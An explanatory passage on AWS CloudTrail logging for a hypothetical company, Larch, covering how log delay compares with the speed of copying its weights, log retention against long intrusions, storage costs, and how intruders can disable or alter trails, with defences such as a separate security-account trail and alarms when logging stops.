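Unit 42 (2026), which handled more than 750 major incidents in 2025, found that preventable gaps such as limited visibility, uneven use of security controls and excessive trust in identities had helped the attackers in over 90% of breaches. The companies in both reports had discovered an intrusion and called for help, so neither report includes thefts that nobody noticed.

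### Delay, retention and switching off the log

At 25 gigabits a second, which large cloud servers can reach, a thief needs 320 seconds to copy 1 TB. CloudTrail's delay is usually about five minutes, so Larch might see the first entry only as the copy was finishing. The 25-second delay in Manivannan and Alharthi's test would leave time to stop most of the copying, but only if an automatic system acted without waiting for a person. Such a system would also cut off legitimate servers whenever it mistook their reads for a theft.

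An investigation months later depends on how long Larch keeps its trail's files, which stay in their bucket indefinitely unless Larch sets a rule to delete them. Mandiant warns against the common practice of keeping logs for only 90 days, because intrusions using the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted 393 days on average. With a 90-day limit, Larch would have deleted the entries from the first ten months by the end of such an intrusion.

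For faster searches, Larch could put the entries in an event data store. AWS charges $0.75 per gigabyte, which includes the first year of storage, and customers can extend the storage period to ten years. If each entry takes 2 kilobytes, the example produces about 62.5 GB a day, and each day's entries would cost roughly $44.

The log's safety also depends on the permissions that control it. Anyone at Larch who is allowed to stop or delete a trail can stop it from delivering read entries. Event history would still record the change, but not the reads that followed. An intruder could also change the trail's settings to exclude larch-weights, delete files from the log bucket, or change that bucket's policy to stop CloudTrail from writing to it. Google Cloud reports that state-backed groups and nearly all the major ransomware gangs now tamper with logs and other evidence.

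Mandiant recommends sending logs to a central store immediately and setting an alarm for when they stop. On AWS, Larch could have its security team run a second trail from an account that Ben and the other engineers cannot change. Larch's servers normally produce about 1.3 million entries an hour, so an alarm could detect within minutes that the log had stopped.
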